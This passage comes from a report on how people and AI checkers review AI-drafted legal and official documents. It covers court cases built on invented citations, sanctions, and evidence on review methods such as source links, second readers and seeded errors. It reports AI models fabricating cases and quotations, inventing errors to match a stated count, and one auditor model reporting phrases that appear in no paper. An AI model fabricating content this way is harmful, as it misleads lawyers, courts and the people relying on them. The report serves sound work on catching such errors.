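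Sonnet missed errors only because it didn't open the lines that exposed them. Across all three conditions, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it opened such a line. People are less consistent. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted some wrong figures even with the source table in front of them. Telling people the true error rate might therefore persuade them to look without making them notice every error.

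Sonnet also rarely made partial checks, whereas the model's ideal reviewer gradually checks more as errors become more common. In a separate test with truthful error rates, Sonnet looked up either no figures or all nine in 96% of its reviews. It checked nothing in most reviews at a 2% error rate, everything in about half at 5%, and everything in all of them at 10% or more. It seems to have calculated whether a full check was worthwhile and acted on the result.

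This makes the experiment weak evidence about human complacency. Sonnet had no other case to prepare for, and it had not grown used to good drafts over several months. If the 3% figure had been true, skipping the full check would have been the right choice at the stated prices, so the fault was in the information Sonnet had. Lijo accepts that the test provides no direct evidence about people, and it covers only one reviewer model, working on a simple task with planted errors.

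Reviewers can also be misinformed about how often drafts are wrong. If a vendor tells a law firm that only 3% of its tool's drafts contain an error, but the firm's documents are harder than those in the vendor's test set, even a careful lawyer could check far too little. Reminding her to stay alert wouldn't correct the figure she relied on.

### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer who spends less time checking may be complacent, or may be responding sensibly to better drafts. With the costs used above, cutting the check from 12 minutes to less than one is reasonable if the draft error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, but a mistake if the rate is still 10%. The check takes the same time in both cases, so timing a reviewer can't show whether she is complacent.

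The important question is how much evidence she has that the drafts are good. Suppose a lawyer fully checks ten AI-drafted briefs, finds nothing wrong and stops checking. If k checked drafts contain no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For ten drafts, this is about 26%. She can't rule out that the tool makes a serious error in one brief out of four, even though her experience feels reassuring. The calculation also assumes that she would have found any error in the ten drafts. If she would miss an omitted exception every time, she can't use her clean record to judge how often the tool omits them.

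A lawyer who stops checking drafts no longer learns how often they are wrong. An unchecked draft seems free of errors unless someone else complains, so her confidence can keep growing without new evidence. She may discover an error only when an opposing lawyer can't find a case she cited.

Haiku's record is a better reason to check less. All 140 of its briefs were clean, so its error rate on that task was probably below 2.1%, less than the 4.5% needed to justify a full check. Lijo calculates that about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show the rate was below that threshold. In a separate comparison, Sonnet checked 20 of Haiku's drafts and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs itself and took 3.2 times as long. At those stakes, skipping the review would have been reasonable.

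The same record may no longer be enough to justify skipping a full check if errors become more harmful. Suppose an escaped error in one of these briefs led to 100 hours of lost work instead of 10, perhaps because a client was about to invest based on the figures. A full check would then be worthwhile if more than 0.45% of drafts had an error, and it would take about 670 clean briefs to show that the rate was lower. A change of model or task can also make the old record irrelevant.

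The habit of skipping checks on low-stakes work can be hard to notice when the work becomes more important. If 5% of a lawyer's drafts have an error and each missed error leads to an hour of lost time, she needn't check them under Lijo's formula. If she uses the same tool for court briefs, where a missed error leads to 10 lost hours, she should check each draft for about 9 minutes. The drafts look as good as before, so she has to recognize from the document's purpose alone that she should slow down.

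Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Much ordinary legal drafting probably falls outside the high-risk category, however. Awareness alone may also do little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias.

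## Errors that passed sign-off in court filings and official reports

Without tests that plant errors for practicing lawyers to find, the best evidence comes from court orders, which describe many real errors that lawyers missed. When a judge finds an invented case in a brief, the lawyers usually have to explain who wrote the brief, who checked it and how. Some explanations have been evasive or false, but the better ones show where the checking failed.

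### False citations and how to find them

The best-known case invented by ChatGPT is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which two New York lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. A judge sanctioned them in June 2023. Other false citations involve real cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches several kinds of mistake with the check that catches each one, but does not estimate how long the checks take. The times below are rough guesses for a lawyer with access to a legal database.

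| Error | Check that finds it | Time per citation |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation and compare the names | 1 minute |
| The case is real, but the quotation is invented | Search the decision for the quoted words | 2 minutes |
| The case is real, but does not support the point | Read the relevant part of the decision | 15 minutes or more |
| A later court has overturned the case | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision | 2 minutes |

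For a brief with 30 citations, each with a quotation, looking up the cases would take half an hour, searching them for the quoted words would take an hour, and reading them would take seven and a half hours. A lawyer who receives the brief an hour before the deadline has time to confirm that the cases exist, but not to check whether they support the argument.

Software mostly speeds up the quick checks. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's guide, has a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. It can flag a citation it can't find, but someone still has to read the case.

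Looking up a citation can also mislead, because an AI draft may give an invented case the citation of a real but unrelated one, so the link works but opens the wrong decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, have occasionally linked invented cases to real ones in this way. In 2023, both displayed the full text of *Varghese* for a few days, with links to the other invented cases it cited, because the judge in *Mata* had attached it to his opinion as an example.

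### Invented cases on both sides

In June 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi ruled that all four lawyers in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, had broken the rules. According to the order, each side had an out-of-state lead lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer who acted as local counsel. The city's lead lawyer used an AI tool for research. Withers's lead lawyer drafted a brief with a program called First Drafts, which she had been using for about six months. Neither checked the citations. The local lawyers signed the briefs without reading them and did not know that their colleagues had used AI.

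The briefs cited six invented cases. Three were supposedly decisions of the same Mississippi court, and one of those had the same judge's initials in its docket number as the Withers case. The court discovered the inventions when it could not find the cases. Neither side seems to have noticed the other's invented cases, although each had good reason to look up its opponent's citations.

The plaintiff's local lawyer then organized a check of every citation in her side's filings, which should have happened before they were filed. It found several more misstatements of law, an invented quotation, and another brief that cited one of the invented cases, none of which the court had listed. Meanwhile, the judge paused the lawsuit and canceled a trial due to start in March.

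### A correction that kept the misstatement

Nobody checked the briefs in the Mississippi case, but in a Delaware case false citations got through even after a junior attorney and a paralegal had checked them. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the man who signed it was head of the AI subcommittee at his law firm. He was in charge of testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help write and shorten arguments. He filed the brief without opening the cases himself or rechecking the citations after his colleagues' review.

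According to the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), opposing counsel reported the invented quotations five days after the filing. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but he had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* to support the claim that fiduciaries (people who must act in someone else's interest) almost always have personal interests aligned with those of the organizations they serve. Will points out that *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such claim.

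Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone could have exposed the invented quotation by searching the decision for its words, but finding the error in the corrected version requires reading the case. Opposing counsel read it and listed the remaining errors, along with similar problems in another brief. The lawyer replied that the cases were real and accused his opponents of seeking an advantage.

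In November 2026, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa reports that the firm avoided joint responsibility because it had trained more than 200 employees and had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output. Will did not send the lawyer to a class on AI ethics, because the lawyer had already taken several and led training himself. He had clearly been informed about the risk, though one case can't show that training is useless.

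### Who notices

Opposing counsel often miss mistakes, even though they gain from finding them. In the California appeal in which 21 of 23 quotations were false, the court found the problem itself. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the other side had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a judge noticed false citations in a motion and waited to see whether the opposing lawyers would use false citations too. They did not, but they flagged only one nonexistent quotation in the motion. The lead lawyer who filed the motion admitted she was wrong to rely on the citations, and fired her firm's junior attorney.

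Some lawyers may not realize that they are using AI output. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A firm's rule that lawyers must check AI drafts wouldn't help someone who thought she was only using a search engine.

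### A judge's opinion and a consultant's report

Judges also sign documents that other people draft. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a defense lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Neals later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had released the draft before his chambers finished its usual review.

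False statements in a judge's opinion can be especially hard to catch later. Because the opinion is real, a lawyer who quotes it accurately passes every check in the table except the citator, which flags the opinion only after another court has criticized or withdrawn it. To find the error sooner, she would have to check the opinion's own citations, which lawyers seldom need to do.

A report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed an automated system that penalizes people on welfare for missing their obligations, and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

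In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it repaid the last installment of its fee. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. But Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. If so, Deloitte's correction, like the one in Delaware, fixed the citation without showing that the claim was right.

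Yuvaraj considers the refund an early model for negligence lawsuits over AI advice. Other consultancies have made similar mistakes. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* that a KPMG publication about AI contained invented material. Outsiders usually learn less about such failures than about false court filings, because no judge orders the firm to explain who checked the draft.

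Official documents can contain errors other than false citations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. Every fact in such a statement could match the transcript while the feelings came from the software, and only the mother could have checked whether those feelings were hers.

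### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In December 2025, when the total was 712, Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that five or six new cases were appearing each day.

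Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions when a court discussed AI use without confirming it. The database covers false arguments as well as false citations. It counts decisions rather than errors, so a ruling about a single false quotation counts the same as a Florida ruling about at least 46 hallucinations (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

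Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no qualified reviewer. Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Only those cases provide much evidence about workflows in which an expert checks an AI draft, and in many of them the lawyer skipped the check.

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, since courts receive millions of documents, but the database can't show whether he is.

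### Why the count gives no error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from the 800 cases without knowing how many court documents lawyers have drafted with AI. The known failures would be 0.8% of 100,000 documents, but only 0.008% of 10 million. Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI text in 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* includes the caveat that "proving it is another matter."

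The number of failures is also uncertain, because errors are counted only if someone notices them and a judge writes about them, and people count them differently. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. UNC Law Library found warnings about invented citations on 889 cases in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases in its count of 100, while journalists who searched published judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 for 2026.

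Invented cases are also much easier to notice than misread ones, which can distort both the total and its trend. Suppose courts detect half of the briefs with invented cases but only 5% of the briefs that misdescribe real ones:

| | Invented cases | Misdescribed cases | All flawed briefs | Flawed briefs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 200 | 400 | 110 |
| Second year | 100 | 300 | 400 | 65 |

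The number of flawed briefs detected falls by 41% in the second year, although lawyers file just as many as in the first. This could happen if better AI tools stopped inventing cases but still misread real ones.

Charlotin's count fell in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure is incomplete. The count also lags behind lawyers' behavior. The Delaware lawyer, for example, filed his brief in January, but the judge did not decide on a sanction until November.

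Errors of omission rarely appear in the database. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A judge might rule against a client because of such a draft without knowing that anything was missing. If the clothing company gave up its claim for the 400 jackets because of an AI draft, no court would see the mistake.

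### The duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later argues from a court document certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make a reasonable inquiry. According to the Mississippi order, judges assess that inquiry objectively, as of the moment of signing, so a lawyer's honest belief that a case exists is not a defense. The rule does not list the checks a lawyer must make.

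American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more specific about AI but is only advisory. It allows lighter checks on tools that have tested well, and calls on lawyers who manage others to set clear policies on AI and supervise its use.

The English High Court took a firmer position in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were invented. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it does when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search. It therefore covers the prosecutor who cited an AI search answer the following year.

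The judges in *Ayinde* also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply. Possible penalties range from a public rebuke to referral to the police in the worst cases.

Other US courts besides the federal appeals court in Denver added requirements in 2026. In late May, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited." A federal magistrate judge in Texas, Davis (2026), requires filers who have used AI to include a certification, and assumes that any document without one involved no AI.

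These rules are clearest about the errors that are easiest to check. A lawyer can verify that *Perconti* exists and that its citation is correct, yet still misdescribe what the court decided. "Accurately cited" could cover the description too, but a busy lawyer might read it as covering only names and page numbers. The Texas certification has a different weakness, since a lawyer may not know that a colleague used AI, as happened with both local lawyers in Mississippi.

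### What a signature certifies

A signature on a brief identifies who is responsible for checking it, but it doesn't show that anyone did, even when several lawyers sign. In Mississippi, two lawyers signed each brief, yet nobody had looked up the invented cases it cited.

Courts generally hold every signer responsible and adjust the penalty to each person's role. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed flawed filings in a patent case had violated Rule 11, and sanctioned them according to their roles. The Mississippi judge held the two lawyers who had used AI more responsible than the two who had only signed. In the Delaware federal case with the last-minute brief, Law360 reports $3,000 in sanctions against the two lawyers other than local counsel.

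This is fair to people with little control over the draft, but it may give local counsel too little reason to insist on more time. If a lawyer can sign a brief that arrived too late to check, apologize, and avoid a fine, late briefs will keep arriving. The Pennsylvania court had tried to prevent this by having local counsel swear in advance to remain responsible under Rule 11, but false citations still got through.

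Delegation causes a related problem. Like the court in Del Biaggio, Will held that a lawyer can't rely on a paralegal's check, because the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable." Taken literally, that rule would require the signer of a long brief to reread every case a colleague had already read. In practice, large firms divide this work, and a signer who never opens the cases relies completely on colleagues whose checks she may not have seen. Will therefore asked the Delaware lawyer questions that most signers could answer before filing, if prompted: what instructions he gave the paralegal, which tools the checkers used, whether any attorney verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits reached the final version.

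### Whether sanctions have changed behavior

The falling count in 2026 can't show whether sanctions work, because lawyers got better tools at the same time. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be more useful. Both groups have access to better models, but lawyers hear more about sanctions and can lose their licenses. If sanctions are changing behavior, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than cases involving people who represent themselves.

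The plaintiff's lead lawyer in Mississippi apologized at a hearing in January 2026. Two documents she filed in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that March contained nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not checked the AI's work.

The fines are often smaller than the cost of checking. At $300 an hour, the nine hours of lookups, word searches and reading needed to check a 30-citation brief would cost $2,700. The Delaware lawyer paid $2,500, and so did a lawyer before the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, who had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying it. If the fine were the only consequence, even a lawyer who was certain to be caught would save money by skipping the check.

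Judges publish their orders, often with names, and may refer lawyers to the bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts case in which the judge removed a California lawyer and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In Oregon, a judge struck the false briefs, permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined the lead lawyer $15,500, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). There was evidence that one of the clients had taken part. The fine followed a state court formula of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The formula is simple to apply, but it sets no fine for misdescribing a real case, the error that takes longest to find.

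Sanctions may have more influence on what lawyers do after someone finds an error. The Fifth Circuit indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware did not sanction a lawyer who had reported his own AI errors. But fear of punishment can encourage lawyers to hide errors. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that its false quotations came from AI. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had intentionally violated his duty to be honest with the court.

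## Review procedures that find more errors

A signature doesn't show that anyone checked a document, so an organization that wants to miss fewer errors has to decide which checks to require. The choice depends on the kind of error. For example, a reviewer who follows a link to a source can catch a wrong figure, but can't tell from the link that the draft left out an exception.

### Links to the source passage

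A drafting tool can link each claim to its source passage. This helps reviewers catch errors of commission, such as invented quotations and wrong figures. The reviewer no longer has to search for the page but still has to open the link and read the passage. In the Stanford trial with debt cases, students who got the relevant quotations along with a recommendation worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

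However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked on the sources. Links can also raise trust without being checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, and people trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found problems or because suspicious people check more. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that citations can misrepresent a source or name one that doesn't exist.

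*HoT* (2025) tested highlighting that tied parts of an AI answer to facts in the question. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to math and reading problems were right. The highlighting made them faster, at about 47 seconds per answer. With it, they accepted 84% of the correct answers but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, when guessing would have caught 50%.

Lijo's model shows how these effects might cancel out. In his example, a well-informed reviewer lets an error through in 0.85% of documents. If links halve the time it takes to find an error, the rate falls to 0.42%. But if the links also make her think the drafts have half as many errors as they really do, the rate returns to 0.85%. If she thinks they have a third as many, it rises to 1.27%, which is worse than without links.

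A firm could have its software record which links a reviewer opened before signing. The record wouldn't prove that the reviewer read the linked passages, but it would show which ones nobody had opened.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also mark the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. MIT and Accenture, a consulting company, tested this in a field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Business researchers at Accenture had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group got a plain draft. Another got a draft with possible errors marked in orange and, below the text, a blue list of items from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group got the same markings, plus purple marking on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

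| Group | Omissions found | Time compared with the plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 17% | |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54% | No statistically significant difference |
| Errors, omissions and likely correct text marked | 48% | 43% longer on the first task, 61% on the second |

People with the plain draft also missed 31% more errors on the first task and 10% more on the second. Marking text that was probably correct seems to have added reading time without helping. The article doesn't report how much longer people took when only errors and omissions were marked, or how many people took part, so the study could have missed a real increase in time.

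Detection of omissions improved most, but people still missed about half of them. The tool also had an advantage that most reviewers lack, because somebody had already put the items it looked for in the prompt. If the lawyer with the 400 jackets didn't mention specially made goods in her prompt, this kind of tool wouldn't list the exception.

Both people and algorithms did the highlighting, so the results show what a good tool might achieve. A fully automatic tool may mark the wrong passages. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, and warns that the estimate is lowest when the model confidently repeats the same false claim. Readers may also assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. The Accenture researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't report separately how many of these errors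 people found.

Highlighting the source has worked better in law, where it helped students find passages in complaints about 30% faster. Labeling the whole text as an early draft takes almost no effort, and it helped Atlassian's reviewers, though they also received a request for feedback.

### Listing the expected issues first

To find omissions, a reviewer can spend 15 minutes listing what the document should contain before she opens the draft. If possible, she also writes down her own answer to the main question. She then compares the draft with her notes. For documents with a fixed format, a team can write the list once and reuse it.

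The evidence that review procedures help people find more errors in AI drafts is mostly indirect. Psychologists call steps that make people think before they accept an answer "cognitive forcing functions," and Ghosh and colleagues trace them to medical checklists and diagnostic time-outs. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, though people found the most effective versions frustrating. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment, asking about a plan's assumptions worked best on its own, and adding what-if questions may have done harm.

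*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, comes closer to testing whether people should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants made one estimate without AI and then another after seeing the AI's estimate, so the researchers could measure how far the AI shifted each person's answer. But because everyone made an unaided estimate first, the study can't show whether doing so reduces the AI's influence. A trial with lawyers could have half of them list the issues before reading a draft, give the others the same extra time with the draft, and count the omissions each group found, but nobody seems to have published one.

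Some tools ask the user questions before they draft, which can make checking worse. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed AI text containing planted violations. When the tool had asked questions first, they reported 23% of the violations next to a point they had answered a question about, compared with 37% of the others. They may have assumed that the AI had followed their answer. A lawyer should check the points covered by her instructions as carefully as the rest.

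The list also has to be specific. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising an AI coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. A reviewer of the jacket draft would have caught the error by asking "Does an exception apply to goods made for one buyer?" instead of a generic question like "Is the law right?"

### A second reviewer who starts fresh

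A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, whatever kind they are. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

The true figure will usually be higher because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10 of every 100 errors are ones that neither reviewer would recognize, and that each reviewer also misses 20 of the other 90. Both reviewers will miss the 10 hard errors and, on average, 20 × 20/90, or 4.4, of the other 90, so about 14% of the errors escape.

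| Errors neither would recognize | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When reviewers share many blind spots, a third one with the same training adds little. Someone with different knowledge would help more.

Researchers who search for medical studies often have two people separately decide which studies are relevant. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a trial by Gartlehner and others in which one person missed 13.4% of the relevant studies on average, and two missed 2.5%. If the two people's misses had been independent, they would have missed 1.8%, which is within the trial's margin of error, so any tendency to miss the same studies seems to have mattered little there. Deciding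 whether a study is relevant is probably easier than noticing a missing legal exception. The second person also adds a lot of time, since using only one cuts the screening time by about 60%.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's marks. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined data on 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms each had two readers. When the first reader wanted a woman to return for tests, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Hiding the decision slightly reduced the number of women called back, mainly by reducing false alarms, and made no clear difference to the number of cancers found.

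The second reading itself finds more cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readings of 99,013 mammograms led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readings led to 82 more. The second readers also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

For an important question, the second lawyer should answer it from the client's documents before seeing the AI draft. Hiding the first reviewer's marks doesn't help if the draft misleads both reviewers.

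### Seeded errors as routine monitoring

A firm can learn how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some in the drafts they check. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

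At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the artificial threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with bags. Some screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, so the 88% may overstate how well they would find real weapons.

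Planted legal errors could be too easy to spot in the same way. A case with an obviously fake name would be a poor test of reviewers. A better test would copy errors the firm has found in its own drafts, including omissions and real cases that don't support the point.

A firm can also use seeded errors to make a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 70% of the seeded errors and 21 real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors, and nine are left. But if the real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only half of them, another 21 are left. The estimate also requires many seeded errors. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 70%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 85%. To get enough data, a firm would have to combine results over several months or across a team.

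Planted errors may help with detection as well as measurement, because they make errors less rare. In the earlier example of a lawyer deciding which of 1,000 citations to open, 2% were wrong. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, she caught 17% of the wrong ones. If planted errors raised the share of wrong citations to 10% and she adjusted her threshold to match, she would catch 46%, but she would also open about 16 more correctly cited cases per 1,000. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests this idea in searches for rare targets and examines whether any benefit extends to targets unlike the planted ones.

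*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines many search experiments, found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got full feedback after every trial. A reviewer who hears "no error" 50 times in a row may learn to stop looking. If a firm gives immediate feedback, it should plant errors in the drafts often enough to prevent this.

A planted error could end up in a court filing. To prevent this, someone other than the reviewer should plant the errors in a copy, keep a list of them, and use software to confirm that none remains in the version that goes out.

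### AI checkers for citations

The checker has to use a database to confirm that a case exists, that its name matches its citation, and that a quotation appears in it, because a model's memory is unreliable. Chen and Yin's *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models on supplying citations without a database, and the best scored below 7 out of 100.

Checking whether a decision supports the point it is cited for takes judgment. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives separate results for each type of planted error. GPT-5 used a research system built for the study, and Claude Opus 4.8 used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Both could search the web and a free database of court decisions.

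| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| A word or two changed in a quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Decision misdescribed | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page cited | 53% | 4% |

Opus found fewer errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings were right, compared with 41% for GPT-5. Neither had reliable access to page numbers, which often appear only in paid databases, so the last row is weak evidence of how well they reason. The free database also lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A lawyer who gets a "not found" result should therefore check a second database before concluding that the case was invented.

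In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the cited text, so access was not a problem. The models caught 93–100% of citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They often missed these errors because the wrong page dealt with the right topic without supporting the claim. Some of these misses may not have been real errors, since legal analysts agreed with the expected answers only 84–88% of the time.

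OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, found 82% of the citations in briefs that gave the wrong page and wrongly flagged 14% of the correct ones. For a brief with 30 citations and one wrong page, a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would read about five court decisions. At 15 minutes each, that would take her 75 minutes instead of seven and a half hours for all 30, with an 18% chance of missing the error. That risk could be reasonable for an internal note, but checking only the flagged citations wouldn't satisfy a court that requires a human to verify every one.

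AI checkers are also worse at noticing missing support than contradictions. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had seven models compare 3,396 short descriptions of New York decisions with the full text of those decisions. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't support. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 97%, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the test.

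Demir and Canbaz suggest that models could vote, since all seven models were wrong about only eight descriptions. But at least four were wrong about 158, so a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone. A lawyer would catch more errors by investigating whenever any model flags a description, but would also get more false alarms.

### AI checkers for whole documents

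Checking a whole document is harder, because the model has to decide what to look at. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in academic papers:

| Papers supplied | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Batches of three and seven | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Six batches of eight | 4 of 144 | 2.8% |

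In the larger batches, the model reported planted phrases that appeared in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel," and gave page numbers for them. Parekh and colleagues treat this as a collapse under a large workload, but each large batch had only one more paper than a small batch in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address and may have failed to open them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, software can catch invented phrases by searching the document for them.

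*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI found more errors in financial documents than people did but raised many more false alarms. The benchmark has 973 documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The best model, GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, scored 48% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, compared with 64% for people. On errors that required reasoning across the document, GPT-4o found 57% and people found 44%, but only 28% of its warnings were right, compared with 85% of theirs. GPT-4o had written the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

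Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two older open models caught 12.1% of planted errors in research papers when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to cross-check the claims. In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), a small model that kept a log of evidence for each criticism found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. About 13% of the log entries it cited didn't match the paper, so a reader would still have to check the entries.

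Telling a checker how many errors to expect is a mistake. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives examples from a grammar test. GPT-4o reported one error in a passage, but when told to expect six, it reported six and made up the other five. A Claude model cut its list from 11 errors to two when told to expect two.

Using several different models helps, as Litvak found with the psychology papers. But an organization should also review work that AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance cases, assuming that AI could detect only some kinds of error. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their accuracy target, even if AI flagged every error of those kinds. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 met it, even though AI flagged only 60%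 of those errors.

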